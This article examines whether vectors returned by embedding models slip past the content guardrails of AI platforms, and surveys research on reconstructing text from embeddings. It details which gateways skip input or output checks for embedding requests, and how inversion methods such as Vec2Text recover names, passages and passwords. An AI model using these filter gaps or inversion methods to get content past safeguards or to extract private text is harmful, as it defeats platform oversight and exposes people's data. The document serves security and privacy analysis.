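# Can unfiltered embeddings leak what text filters block?

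## What embeddings are and where output filters skip them

An embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers that a machine-learning model computes from text, an image or other data, so that similar inputs get similar lists. Search engines, chatbots and recommendation systems use embeddings because comparing two lists of numbers takes only simple arithmetic. Companies that sell access to chat models often sell embedding models too, and many offer automatic filters that check what customers send to a model and what it returns. On several of these platforms, the filters do not check the embeddings a model returns. Whether this matters depends on how much of the original data an embedding preserves and who receives it.

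### From sentences to vectors

The model that turns an input into an embedding is an embedder. Its developers train it on large numbers of examples until related inputs get vectors that lie close together. Suppose a toy embedder returns only two numbers per sentence, and gives these results:

- "The cat slept on the sofa": (0.8, 0.6)
- "A kitten napped on the couch": (0.6, 0.8)
- "The bank raised its rates": (0.8, −0.6)

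The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which captures how nearly two vectors point the same way. To compute it for vectors a and b, multiply the matching entries, add the products, and divide by the two lengths multiplied together:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) / (|a| × |b|)

The length |a| is the square root of a₁² + a₂². All three toy vectors have length 1, since 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, so the division leaves the sum of products unchanged.

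| Pair | Sum of products | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and kitten | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 | 0.96 |
| Cat and bank | 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × (−0.6) | 0.28 |
| Kitten and bank | 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × (−0.6) | 0 |

The cat and kitten sentences score 0.96 on a scale from −1, for opposite directions, to 1, for identical ones, even though they share only the words "on" and "the". A search for "cat" by embedding would find the second sentence, which a keyword search would miss. Google's guide to the embedding models in its Gemini API, *Embeddings*, includes the same exercise with a real model, comparing two questions about the purpose of life with one about baking a cake.

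Real vectors are much longer. OpenAI's two current embedders return 1,536 and 3,072 numbers by default, according to its *Vector embeddings*, and Google's return 3,072. The length of the vector does not depend on the length of the input, so a single word gets as many numbers as the longest text OpenAI's embedders accept. That limit is 8,192 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or about ten pages by OpenAI's estimate of 800 tokens per page.

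A vector is also specific to the embedder that produced it. Google warns that its two current embedders, gemini-embedding-001 and gemini-embedding-2, produce incompatible vectors, so a customer who switches between them must re-embed the whole collection. The newer embedder, which Google last updated in April 2026, places images, audio, video and PDF files in the same space as text, so a written query can retrieve a photograph.

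### Who uses embeddings and who ends up holding them

Search is the most familiar use of embeddings. A developer embeds every document in a collection and saves the vectors in a vector database, which supports search by similarity. When a user types a query, the software embeds it too and returns the documents whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the query's vector. Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software then pastes the retrieved documents into the chatbot's prompt so that the model can answer from a company's own files.

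Classification works differently because it uses the vector itself as the evidence. OpenAI's guide demonstrates this on 1,000 Amazon food reviews. The company embedded each review, trained a standard statistical model on four fifths of the vectors, and had it predict the star ratings of the rest. The predictions were off by an average of 0.39 stars on a scale of 1 to 5. OpenAI gives no baseline, and because food reviews cluster at the extremes, some of that accuracy might come from guessing the most common rating. Still, the company describes the embedding as "very rich and information dense".

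The rating exercise is a mild example of probing, which means predicting a property of the original text or image, such as its topic or its author's sex, from its embedding. Inversion reconstructs the text or image itself.

Several parties can hold a vector. The developer who sent the text receives the vector first, and already has the text. The vector then usually goes to a database, which may run on the developer's own machines or on those of a large cloud provider or a specialist such as Pinecone, Weaviate or Qdrant. The embedding company may also keep a copy for a while. According to OpenAI's documentation from autumn 2026, the company keeps abuse-monitoring logs for its embeddings endpoint (the address to which a program sends requests) for 30 days, and those logs may contain both prompts and responses. OpenAI also allows customers to share their embeddings online, because customers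 own both their inputs and their outputs.

### Where filters sit in a request

Platforms usually call a filter a "guardrail". Many guardrails run in a gateway, which is software that sits between an application and the models it calls. *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway*, from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, describes such a gateway as a proxy that intercepts both prompts and responses. Customers use Cloudflare's gateway to reach models from many vendors.

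*Configure guardrails for Unity AI Gateway endpoints*, an undated page from the data-platform company Databricks, describes the sequence more fully. Databricks still labels the feature as beta. An input filter checks each request before the gateway forwards it to the model. If the request passes, the model runs, and an output filter checks the response before the gateway sends it to the application. Either filter can block the exchange, in which case the application gets an error message, or sanitize the text, for instance by replacing an email address with a placeholder.

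Input and output filters suit different checks. Databricks offers its template against jailbreaks (prompts written to make a model break its safety rules) only for inputs, and its template against invented facts only for outputs. Its templates for personal information and for hateful or violent content work on both, since a harmless question can lead to a harmful answer.

Databricks' gateway extracts the text of a single message and sends it, along with a written policy, to a second language model, which judges whether the text breaks the policy. Other platforms use classifiers trained on text, and in some cases on images. An embedder returns a list of 1,536 decimals, so an ordinary output filter has no text or image to check. None of the platforms discussed below documents a filter that takes vectors as input.

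### Platforms that check the text going in

Cloudflare's *Supported model types*, last updated on 24 August 2026, states the exemption most directly. Cloudflare evaluates both prompts and responses for models that generate text, but only prompts for embedding models, because their responses consist of numbers that are "not meaningful for moderation". It also defaults to checking only the prompt when the gateway cannot identify the type of model a customer is calling. Cloudflare says elsewhere that both exemptions apply whether or not the response is streamed.

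The gateway company Portkey, whose product is now called Prisma AIRS AI Gateway, also applies only input guardrails to embedding requests, but for a slightly different reason. Its page, last modified on 28 October 2026, states that embeddings have "no model-generated output to evaluate", whereas Cloudflare argued that the numbers are meaningless to a moderator. Portkey also exempts responses to its "Decisions" requests, which return an answer of a fixed type, on the ground that they contain no free text.

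In an undated guide to guardrails for embeddings, Portkey warns that sensitive customer data can leak into vector databases without such guardrails. It recommends an input check for personal and health information before any text reaches the embedder.

Portkey may still return a vector for a text that fails an input check. Customers can run guardrails asynchronously, which records a violation without delaying the request, or configure a failed check to let the request proceed. Portkey's guardrails also check only the text in a message and skip any images. If the same holds for embedding requests, then when someone sends an image to an embedder that accepts them, neither the image nor its vector would be checked.

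When the input filter is on and enforced, every vector that leaves the platform comes from text that has already passed that filter. Exempting vectors from the output filter then means only that the same content isn't checked a second time.

### Platforms that check neither side by default

The second arrangement also omits the input check. Databricks' guardrails work only on endpoints that serve a chat interface, and the company excludes embedding endpoints because "they do not produce a message that an LLM-based evaluator can inspect". That reason justifies omitting the output filter but not the input filter, because a language model could inspect the text a customer submits for embedding as easily as it inspects a chat prompt.

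An older Databricks gateway appears to have applied guardrails to text sent to embedding models. Microsoft's *Configure AI Gateway on model serving endpoints*, which documents that gateway for Databricks customers on Microsoft's cloud, rules out only output guardrails for embedding models. Microsoft also limits each embedding request to 16 texts when guardrails are in use, which would serve no purpose if the guardrails ignored embedding requests. The documentation for Databricks's newer gateway describes narrower coverage.

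Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells access to models through Bedrock. AWS's *Supported Regions and models for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, in the edition for its European Sovereign Cloud, lists 17 models that Bedrock's guardrails do not support. Nine of them are embedding models from Amazon, Cohere and TwelveLabs. The page is undated, but it cannot be older than spring 2026, because it lists OpenAI's GPT 5.5, whose dated version is from that April. A request that names both a guardrail and one of the 17 models fails with an error, but succeeds if the customer removes the guardrail. Developers who want embeddings from Bedrock therefore have to request them without the built-in filter.

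The list is not specific to embeddings. The other eight entries include speech and video models and two of OpenAI's text models, whose output a filter could read, and AWS cautions, "Don't infer guardrail support from the model type." The version of the page in AWS's main documentation has no list and refers customers to each model's description. AWS also provides an operation named ApplyGuardrail that checks any content a customer supplies without calling a model. A developer can run a document through it first and embed the document only if it passes, but the check happens only if the developer adds that step.

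Microsoft's position varies by product. *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)*, an undated page for the older version of Microsoft's Foundry platform, covers models that customers deploy through serverless APIs, where Microsoft runs the machines and customers send requests. By default, Microsoft filters these models for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, except for embedding models and time series models, which forecast sequences of numbers. Microsoft gives no reason for the exception, but it may be that both kinds of model return numbers. As on Bedrock, a developer can check the text by calling a separate service, Azure AI Content Safety.

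Microsoft says the guardrails in the current version of Foundry apply to all the models Azure sells except audio models such as Whisper. Read literally, that includes embedders, which suggests that Microsoft now checks at least the text sent to them. However, Microsoft's detailed tables of default policies for OpenAI's models on Azure do not confirm this. They list the checks that apply to the prompts and completions of text, vision, image-generation and audio models, but do not mention embedders.

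Under this second arrangement, a vector can represent text that no filter has examined, unless the developer added a check. The input filter is then missing as well as the output filter, and existing tools could more easily supply the input filter.

### What OpenAI and Google document

Neither OpenAI nor Google says whether it filters its embedding endpoint. The only statement about content in OpenAI's embeddings guide is that customers are responsible for ensuring that their input complies with the law and the company's terms. OpenAI's moderation guide explains how developers can get safety scores for both the input and the output of a request. These scores are available for the two interfaces that generate text, Responses and Chat Completions, with no mention of embeddings. They don't block anything automatically; the developer decides how to use them. Developers could screen material before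 embedding it by using a free standalone endpoint that scores any text or image.

Some checking may happen afterwards. OpenAI logs embedding requests by default for abuse monitoring, and these logs can include both the content and the results of automatic classifiers. OpenAI does not specify which classifiers, if any, it runs on embedding requests.

Google's documentation has just as little about filtering. A 2025 version of the reference for its embedding call lists four fields that a developer can fill in: the content, the type of task, a title and the desired vector length. None is a safety setting. In a notice on responsible use in its embeddings guide, Google says that, unlike generative models, which create new content, its embedder is intended only to change the format of the customer's data. The notice makes users fully responsible for both the data they put in and the resulting embeddings.

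## Three views on leaving embeddings unfiltered

Google says its embedder only changes the format of a customer's data, which can support two opposite views. One is that the embedder adds nothing, so a platform has nothing new to check when it returns the vector. The other is that the vector still contains the content, so anyone who receives it may be able to recover that content. A third view is that platforms should decide case by case, based on what text each vector came from and who will receive it.

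People who write about these positions are often answering different questions. The platforms explain why they do not check vectors for harmful or unwanted content. Security specialists and regulators worry mostly about confidential data in vector databases and rarely mention output filters, so applying their views to filters takes some inference.

### The case for exempting vectors

Cloudflare, Databricks and Portkey come closest to defending the exemption in writing. Their reasons all concern what a filter could do with a vector, not whether vectors are safe to give to anyone.

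Some people apparently go further and assume that nobody can recover a text from its vector. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, report a "common implicit assumption" that embeddings are "privacy-preserving by construction", because they keep a text's meaning and discard its wording. Xiao (2026), in *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models*, also writes that people widely assume embeddings are safe and irreversible. All three researchers raise the assumption to refute it and name no one who holds it. It may well be common, since people seldom write down what they take for granted, but the platforms' stated reasons do not depend on it.

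There is a good case for leaving embeddings unfiltered, even if someone can recover the text from them. A person who opens a vector sees only numbers, not a readable insult or instructions for building a weapon. A text classifier run on those numbers would give arbitrary results, so it would block harmless requests and give customers false confidence in the requests it allowed.

Two further arguments support the exemption, although the platforms' explanations do not state them explicitly. The first is that the customer usually supplied the text. A chat model may tell customers something dangerous that they did not know, but an embedder only represents what they sent in another form. The customer also usually receives the result, and an output filter acts when the platform returns the vector, so it would not stop a thief from copying that vector from a database later. The second argument is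 that an enforced input filter has already covered the content.

Both arguments hold only under certain conditions. An application might forward vectors to users or business partners who never saw the text. Platforms that also omit the input check, such as Databricks and Bedrock, may have no earlier check to rely on.

### The case for protecting a vector like its text

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) gave the best-known statement of the opposite view in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*. They trained a model to reconstruct short texts from embeddings, and concluded that embeddings need the same precautions as the text itself. Willison (2024), a programmer, applied this conclusion in a blog post named after the paper, advising developers who keep embeddings of private data in a vector database to give them "the same level of protection as the original text". His advice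 covers only private data, and by the same rule the embedding of a published article needs no more protection than the article.

This view rests on the principle that confidentiality does not depend on format. A hospital that locked away its patient notes but left scans of them in an open folder would not have protected them. If software can turn a vector back into the notes, the vector is also a copy. Elaasar and Lopes note that organizations storing only embeddings, perhaps to comply with a policy of keeping as little data as possible, may still hold recoverable text. With a single rule for text and vectors, operators also do not have to guess how good inversion will become. Vectors can sit in a database for years while inversion methods improve, and an operator cannot recall a copy that has already leaked.

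The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, includes inversion among them but does not go as far as Willison. *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, an entry in its 2025 list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models, covers five risks: inversion, by which attackers can "recover significant amounts of source information"; unauthorized access; leaks between customers who share a database; poisoned data; and unwanted changes in a model's behavior.

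OWASP recommends four kinds of protection for the database and its documents: access controls that follow users' permissions, checks on where data comes from, labels that control who can see it, and logs of what the system retrieves. None of these is specific to inversion. In OWASP's example of a leak, a shared database returns one group's embeddings in response to another group's query, which could expose business information through an ordinary search, without inversion.

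OWASP (2026) released a new edition of its list on 3 August, with evidence from thousands of real security incidents. Vector and embedding weaknesses dropped from eighth to ninth, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, a reference page for programmers. The drop is weak evidence about inversion because the list ranks risks against one another. Misinformation and runaway use of computing resources moved above embeddings, while careless handling of model output fell below. The rank also applies to the whole category, which in 2025 included poisoned data and weak access controls. When OWASP (2026) announced the edition in September, it explained that it had tested experts' judgment against the incident record, but did not mention embeddings.

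Germany's federal and state data protection authorities address vector databases more directly. Their joint body, the DSK, published *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025), which gives guidance on retrieval-augmented generation. An operator needs a legal basis to run personal data through an embedder and store it in a vector database. People can demand access to their data there and have the operator correct or delete it. The DSK recommends limiting access to the database by role. It also asks operators to check whether embedding a document still serves the purpose for which they collected the data, because embedding makes the data searchable by meaning.

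This does not settle whether a vector on its own is personal data. The database that the DSK describes stores each passage of text next to its vector, so it would contain personal data even if the vectors revealed nothing. The DSK names data poisoning and membership inference (working out whether a particular record is in a dataset) as attacks to guard against, but does not name inversion. It also remarks that nobody can trace exactly what an embedding means. It presents this as a shortcoming in transparency, not as a reason for leniency, though supporters of the exemption could cite it.

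Willison, OWASP and the DSK do not ask platforms to run an output filter on embeddings, but taking "the same level of protection" literally would require one. An output filter checks a chat model's reply even when it repeats the prompt, so by that standard, the customer already having the text is no reason to skip checking the vector. If a platform already checks the text before computing the vector, and blocks what fails, the two sides have little left to disagree about.

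### The case for judging a vector by its source and recipient

Elaasar and Lopes come close to the third view. They recommend that stored embeddings have access controls and retention policies "appropriate to the source text", so vectors of patients' questions would need more care than vectors of encyclopedia entries. They do not say that the rules should also vary with the recipient, but the attacker they have in mind holds the vector, lacks the text, knows which embedder produced the vector and can query that embedder. A customer who has just submitted the text does not fit that description, because the customer already has it.

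The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, covers data in general in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Under these guidelines, the same data can be personal for one organization and anonymous for another. Data is anonymous for an organization if it does not relate to a person, or if the organization could not identify the person it relates to by "means reasonably likely to be used".

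In one of the EDPB's examples, a hospital sends excerpts from patient records to an independent research institute. The excerpts do not identify anyone by themselves, so whether they are personal data for the institute depends on what it could do with them. By the same reasoning, if the hospital sent embeddings of patient notes instead, the vectors would be personal data for an institute that could reconstruct names from them, and might be anonymous for one that could not.

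The test is stricter than this may suggest:

- A recipient that cannot identify people itself, but could easily hire someone who can, still has the means to do so.
- A contract that forbids identification does not count as a legal prohibition, and the EDPB cautions against relying on a recipient's lack of motivation.
- A company that processes data on a client's behalf, as a vector database host may do, has to treat the data as personal whenever it is personal for the client.
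- A technique can succeed even if it identifies only one person in a large dataset, provided its user can be confident enough that the result is right. A low average success rate for inversion would therefore not be enough to make vectors anonymous.

The EDPB adopted the guidelines as a draft in July 2026 and invited comments until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). Applying them to embeddings is an inference, and neither they nor the DSK's guidance establishes whether a vector on its own is personal data. The guidelines also cover only personal data, which is just part of what filters look for. Instructions for making a weapon are not personal data, so privacy law does not determine whether a platform should return their embedding.

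Judging each case separately saves operators from protecting vectors that don't need it, but someone has to make each judgment and keep it up to date. The EDPB recommends periodic reassessment because identification tends to get easier over time. A platform is also poorly placed to judge, because it knows who requested a vector but not who will eventually hold it.

### Where the views disagree

The table applies each view to four cases, which its supporters did not themselves work through.

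| Case | Exempt vectors | Protect like the text | Judge by source and recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer gets back the vector of a text it just sent | No filter | Check it as if it were the text | No filter |
| An outside company hosts vectors of patient notes | No filter | Protect like the notes | Protect like the notes |
| A business partner gets vectors of private messages but not the messages | No filter | Protect like the messages | Depends on whether the partner could recover the messages |
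| Anyone can download vectors of published articles | No filter | No restriction | No restriction |

Some people would protect every vector like its text, and others would judge each case. These two groups disagree only about recipients who already have the text or cannot recover it. Supporters of the exemption disagree with both groups about the patient notes, at least if they believe that vectors cannot be turned back into text as well as that they are unsuited to moderation.

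Five questions divide the views:

1. How much of a text can someone recover from its vector? Exact-match rates for short texts run from 6% in one of Elaasar and Lopes' tests to the 92% that Morris and colleagues reported. The less anyone can recover, the weaker the case for treating a vector as a copy of the text.
2. What access does recovery take? If an attacker must be able to query the embedder, or needs many examples of its output, then it makes sense to distinguish between recipients who have that access and recipients who do not.
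3. Can a machine detect sensitive or harmful content in a vector? Text classifiers cannot, but a classifier trained on vectors might, much as OpenAI's model predicted star ratings from the embeddings of food reviews. If so, the platforms could no longer argue that a filter has nothing to work with.
4. Does the recipient learn anything new? A customer who wrote the text presumably learns little from its vector, while a database host or a thief might learn a great deal.
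5. Can operators afford the defenses? If protecting vectors costs little in money or search quality, operators can treat every vector like its text without waiting for answers to the other four questions.

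## How much text can be recovered from an embedding

### How much text a vector has room for

The storage size of a vector sets an upper limit on how much text can be recovered from it. Computers usually store each number in a vector as 32 bits (binary digits). A vector of 1,536 numbers, the default length for the smaller of OpenAI's two current embedders, takes up 1,536 × 32 = 49,152 bits.

A short text needs far fewer bits. If each token comes from a vocabulary of about 32,000, identifying one takes about 15 bits, because 15 binary digits can distinguish 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possibilities.

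| Length of text | Bits needed at 15 per token | Share of the vector's 49,152 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 32 tokens (about 25 words) | 480 | 1% |
| 3,276 tokens | 49,140 | 100% |
| 8,000 tokens | 120,000 | 244% |

At this rate, the vector could hold a 32-token sentence about 100 times over, but not a document close to the longest that OpenAI's embedders accept. The real limit is probably higher than 3,276 tokens, since a token needs 15 bits only if every token is equally likely, and language is predictable enough for compression software to do better. But in *Do text embeddings perfectly encode text?* (The Gradient, 2024), an essay on inversion research, Morris notes that a vector has a fixed number of bits, so beyond some length it can no longer store a text perfectly.

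A vector can have room for a text without containing it. An embedder could use all 1,536 numbers to record topic and tone. Or it could add up one fixed vector per word, which would give "Alice likes Bob" and "Bob likes Alice" the same result however many numbers it returned. Each step in an embedder can only keep or lose information about the text, and Morris points out that some common steps lose it, such as setting every negative number to zero.

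Someone may be able to recover a text from an embedding that loses information, as long as no other plausible text has the same vector. A 32-token sentence needs only 1% of the space available in the vector, but experiments are needed to show whether embedders actually keep that much information.

### From loose words to whole sentences

In an early study, *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, Song and Raghunathan (2020) tried to recover the words in a sentence but not their order. They embedded 100,000 sentences from books and trained models to predict the words from the vectors. Their best result with only query access came from vectors made by the language model ALBERT. Their method found 72% of the words in the original sentences, and 77% of the words it predicted were right. The F1 score, which combines those two percentages, was 74. For the three other embedders, F1 was between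 55 and 63. Training on Wikipedia instead of on other books lowered F1 by only two to five points, so an attacker did not need texts of the same kind as the target.

Li, Xu and Song (2023), in *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect*, argued that methods that recover a set of words from an embedding reveal less than their scores suggest. In their tests, these methods mostly found very common words that carry little information. Even a fully correct set of words leaves out their order, so someone who recovers "Alice", "likes" and "Bob" from "Alice likes Bob" might conclude that Bob likes Alice.

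Li and colleagues instead trained a language model to write out a sentence from its vector, one word at a time. Across five embedders, the model reached F1 scores of 53 to 63 on casual chat sentences, while the better of the two older methods scored 36 to 41. Its lead was much smaller on Wikipedia sentences, where it scored 34 to 37 against 30 to 34. The Wikipedia sentences were longer and contained 46,567 different names of people, places and other entities, compared with 1,425 in the chat collection.

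F1 ignores word order, so later studies rely on two stricter measures. Exact match is the share of reconstructions that count as identical to the original under the study's matching rule. BLEU scores a reconstruction from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences, usually one to four words long, it shares with the original. "Bob likes Alice" contains every word of "Alice likes Bob" but shares no two-word sequence with it, so it scores high on F1 and low on BLEU.

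The older methods barely worked by these measures. Morris and colleagues tested both on 32-token passages from Wikipedia. Predicting unordered words scored 0.3 on BLEU but 51 on F1, and generating a sentence scored 1.0 on BLEU but 47 on F1. Neither method reproduced any passage exactly.

### Guess, re-embed, compare, correct

Morris and colleagues' own method, Vec2Text, does not try to get the text right in one attempt. It works in a loop:

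1. A language model that has learned from millions of texts and their embeddings looks at the target vector and writes a guess.
2. The software sends the guess to the same embedder that produced the target vector, and gets back the guess's own vector.
3. It subtracts one vector from the other to find how far, and in what direction, the guess is off.
4. Another language model takes the guess, both vectors and the difference between them, and writes a corrected guess, which goes back to step 2.

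The loop helps because checking a guess is much easier than producing a perfect one. According to Morris's essay in The Gradient, the first guess usually has the right topic and some of the right words, but in the wrong order. Its vector is still close to the target, and the remaining difference contains information about what to fix.

The researchers published an example in which the original text is a one-sentence biography of Nabo Gass, a German painter and glass artist born in Ebingen on 25 August 1954. The table shows how each part of the sentence changed from round to round.

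| Round | Name | Date of birth | Birthplace | Occupation | Cosine similarity to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (initial guess) | Nabo Gass | 11 August 1974 | Erlangen | artist | 0.85 |
| 2 | Nabo Gass | b. 18 August 1954 | Egeland | German painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
| 3 | Nabo Gass | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen | German painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
| 4 (exact match) | Nabo Gass | 25 August, 1954 | Ebingen | German painter and glass artist | 1.00 |

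The unusual name was right from the start, but the date and town took three rounds. The round 2 guess had a similarity of 0.99 but gave the wrong day and town, so high similarity does not guarantee correct facts. Rounds 3 and 4 differed only by a comma, and even that changed the vector.

A similarity of exactly 1 also confirms that the guess is right, provided that no other text has the same vector. Li and colleagues had pointed out that two texts can in principle share a vector, because embedders usually average over the tokens in a text. Earlier research had even found pairs of texts with similar embeddings and no words in common. Morris and colleagues saw no sign that this caused problems in their tests. An attacker who can run the comparison would therefore often know which reconstructions to trust, and under the EDPB's draft guidelines such confidence counts toward identifying a person.

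### What Vec2Text recovered

The best-known result concerns GTR-base, an embedder that anyone can download. Morris and colleagues trained Vec2Text on five million Wikipedia passages, each cut to 32 tokens, and tested it on others of the same length. The initial guesses had a BLEU score of 31.9, and none was exact. After 50 rounds of correction, 40.6% of the reconstructions were exact. This rose to 92% when the software also kept several candidate texts at each round, selecting those whose vectors were closest to the target.

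*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* also reports results on web-page passages for text-embedding-ada-002, an older OpenAI embedder that can be queried but not inspected. The method recovered 60.9% of passages of about 32 tokens word for word, and 8.0% of passages of about 81 tokens.

In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis, Langerak and colleagues (2025) set out to check these unexpectedly strong results. They confirmed the two they could test directly, but could not check the 60.9% because Morris and colleagues never released the inversion model that produced it.

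| Embedder | Average length in tokens | BLEU, initial guess | BLEU, final | Exact match, original study | Exact match, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base | 32 | 31.9 | 97.3 | 92.0% | 94.0% |
| OpenAI's ada-002 | 32 | 26.2 | 83.4 | 60.9% | Model unavailable |
| OpenAI's ada-002 | 81 | 17.0 | 55.0 | 8.0% | 8.1% |

Seputis and colleagues used the original team's released inversion models rather than training their own. Their study therefore confirms that those models perform as reported, but it does not show that another team could build equally good ones.

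Morris and colleagues also tested Vec2Text on notes from critical-care patients. The public version of the notes has no names, so they used a version in which other researchers had inserted invented names, and kept only notes that contained at least one name. They again cut each note to 32 tokens. Vec2Text recovered 89.2% of the full names, up from 10.8% in the initial guesses, although it had been trained on Wikipedia, not medical records. It reproduced only 26% of the shortened notes exactly.

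Exact match is a poor measure of privacy here, because a reconstruction can garble the abbreviations in a note and still name the patient. Errors did sometimes affect sensitive details, as in one published example where "Rhona Arntson" became "Rhona Arpson". Generic medical terms such as "arrived" were easier to recover than specific ones such as "hypoxic", so someone might learn who the patient was more reliably than what was wrong with them.

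More searching could recover more text than these figures show. Morris and colleagues stopped at 50 rounds and eight candidates, and found that results kept improving as they searched more, though by less and less.

### Recovery without feedback

Vec2Text has to query the embedder again for every correction. To see how much this matters, Morris and colleagues trained a version that corrects its guesses without re-embedding them. After 50 rounds, that version had reproduced 4.2% of the texts exactly, compared with 52.0% for the version with feedback. (Both figures are lower than 92% because neither version kept several candidates in play.)

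Xiao's inverter, published in February 2026, is designed to work without this feedback. It is a diffusion model that starts with a blank for every token, fills in all the blanks at once, and revises them over eight passes, using the target vector as a guide. The embedder is needed only beforehand, to produce training examples.

Xiao initially reported a token accuracy of 81.3% on 32-token texts, and Xiao's summary of the work still gives that number. According to a revision of the paper on 18 February, it is a training figure and does not show how the inverter performs on new texts. The best exact-match rate was 13.1%. Even 81.3% accuracy would leave about six wrong tokens in each text, enough to change a name or a date.

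Xiao's embedders and texts differed from those of Morris and colleagues, so 13.1% and 92% are not a controlled comparison. Together with the 4.2%, though, they suggest that exact recovery depends heavily on being able to test guesses. Other methods need less access, and *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) summarizes several of them.

### How length affects recovery

The exact-match rate drops quickly as texts get longer, partly because one wrong token makes the whole text fail. A method that gets each token right 97% of the time, independently of the others, would reproduce about 38% of 32-token texts (0.97³²) but only about 8% of 81-token texts (0.97⁸¹).

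Vec2Text had a similar result with OpenAI's older embedder. At 81 tokens it reproduced only 8.0% of passages exactly, but its F1 score was still 84, so most of the words were there. A reader of those reconstructions would usually have known what the passage was about and many of its details. The drop in exact matches from 60.9% to 8.0% was therefore larger than the loss of content.

The recovered text does eventually lose the original's content. Morris and colleagues tested Vec2Text on public text collections it had not been trained on, and Seputis and colleagues repeated some of the tests. The table gives BLEU scores for seven collections, one of which, MS MARCO, resembles the training data.

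| Collection | Average length in tokens | Original study | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora questions | 15.7 | 95.5 | 95.1 |
| Signal-1M tweets | 23.7 | 80.7 | 57.7 |
| MS MARCO web passages | 72.1 | 59.6 | 58.1 |
| Climate-Fever passages | 73.4 | 44.9 | 54.8 |
| Natural Questions passages | 94.7 | 32.7 | 14.7 |
| BioASQ biomedical texts | 127.4 | 22.8 | 8.6 |
| TREC-News articles | 128.0 | 14.5 | 7.9 |

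Both studies show the same downward trend, but the replication found considerably weaker recovery on several collections. Seputis and colleagues suspect that the original team used versions of the inversion model that had trained for longer. The original study also tested as few as 90 texts for some collections, while the replication tested 200 for each. For material unlike the training data, the lower scores are probably the safer estimate of what the released model can recover, but a better-trained model might recover more.

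Shorter texts can be harder to recover than longer ones. The inversion model for 32-token texts had not been released, so Seputis and colleagues tested the one for texts of up to 128 tokens on passages cut to 32. It recovered only 4.8% of them exactly, and its BLEU score was 43.4, compared with 54.3 on passages of 81 tokens. The researchers concluded that inversion models do best near the length they were trained on, but had no clear explanation for the poor result at 32 tokens.

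Length cannot be the whole explanation, because that model did very well on Quora questions, which are shorter still. It may have done worse on the web passages because they broke off mid-sentence, while the questions were complete. Its training data was mostly whole passages and would have contained few such breaks, but nobody has tested this explanation. An attacker who does not know what sort of text a vector came from might need several inversion models.

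Morris and colleagues tested no text longer than 128 tokens, so their results provide little evidence about recovering a ten-page document from a single vector. The arithmetic also makes perfect recovery of such a document doubtful. Developers of search systems often embed each passage of a document separately. This improves search but also keeps each text closer to the lengths at which inversion works, though many passages are still longer than 128 tokens.

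### How subject and phrasing affect recovery

Topics are difficult to compare when the texts also differ in length, but some of the collections that Morris and colleagues tested all average about 128 tokens. Their BLEU scores ranged from 14.5 for news articles to 25.8 for a collection of medical texts. Vec2Text was generally better at recovering words that were common in its training data, although it also recovered some that did not appear there.

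Elaasar and Lopes controlled for length more deliberately. They selected 800 texts in each of five categories, all 60 to 80 characters long (roughly one short sentence). They trained new Vec2Text models for three embedders: GTR-base, Mistral's mistral-embed, and text-embedding-3-small, which OpenAI still sells. The table shows the percentage of texts recovered exactly, ignoring capital letters and surrounding spaces.

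| Category | GTR-base | OpenAI | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related prompts | 14.8 | 47.4 | 31.6 |
| General prompts | 11.1 | 24.5 | 18.5 |
| Paraphrased general prompts | 8.1 | 19.8 | 12.6 |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0 | 14.4 | 9.9 |
| Short code snippets | 6.0 | 9.8 | 7.0 |

The order of the categories is nearly the same for all three embedders, with health prompts at the top and code at the bottom. Elaasar and Lopes picked the health prompts by searching for keywords such as "symptom" and "vaccine" in a large collection of instructions to chatbots. Many follow a template like "What are the symptoms of...", which may be why they were easier to recover. The prompts are not patient records, and the result does not show that medical text in general is easy to invert.

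Code might be harder to recover because a single misplaced bracket prevents a match, or because the language model had seen little code, but the study did not distinguish between these explanations. A rate of 9.8% would still matter to a company whose snippets contained passwords or access keys.

Elaasar and Lopes created the paraphrased prompts by having a language model reword each general prompt while keeping its meaning. The exact-match rate fell for every embedder, including from 24.5% to 19.8% for OpenAI's. Inverters may favor familiar wording, which would make unusual wording harder to recover. Still, the inverter recovered the exact wording of almost one in five paraphrases from OpenAI's embeddings, which would be very unlikely if the embedder kept only a text's meaning.

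Passwords are a more extreme test because many have no meaning that an embedder could preserve in place of the spelling. Seputis and colleagues embedded 3,000 real passwords from a 2015 leak with OpenAI's older embedder and ran the released Vec2Text model on the vectors. The model exactly recovered 36% of the passwords labeled easy, 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones, although nobody had trained it on passwords. The easy ones averaged 3.5 tokens and the hard ones 11.2, so the hard passwords were longer as well as more random. The same test with GTR-base recovered none. The researchers could not say why, though they suggest that its inversion model had learned from less data.

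Two studies of the GTR-base embedder also show that recovery depends heavily on the attacker's effort. Morris and colleagues reproduced 92% of Wikipedia passages from its vectors. Elaasar and Lopes reproduced 9.0%, even though their passages were probably shorter and their matching rule was looser. The inversion model Elaasar and Lopes used was trained on web pages instead of Wikipedia, made at most five corrections instead of 50, and followed only one candidate at a time. An exact-match rate therefore describes an attack on a particular kind of text, and a low rate is weak evidence that an embedder is safe.

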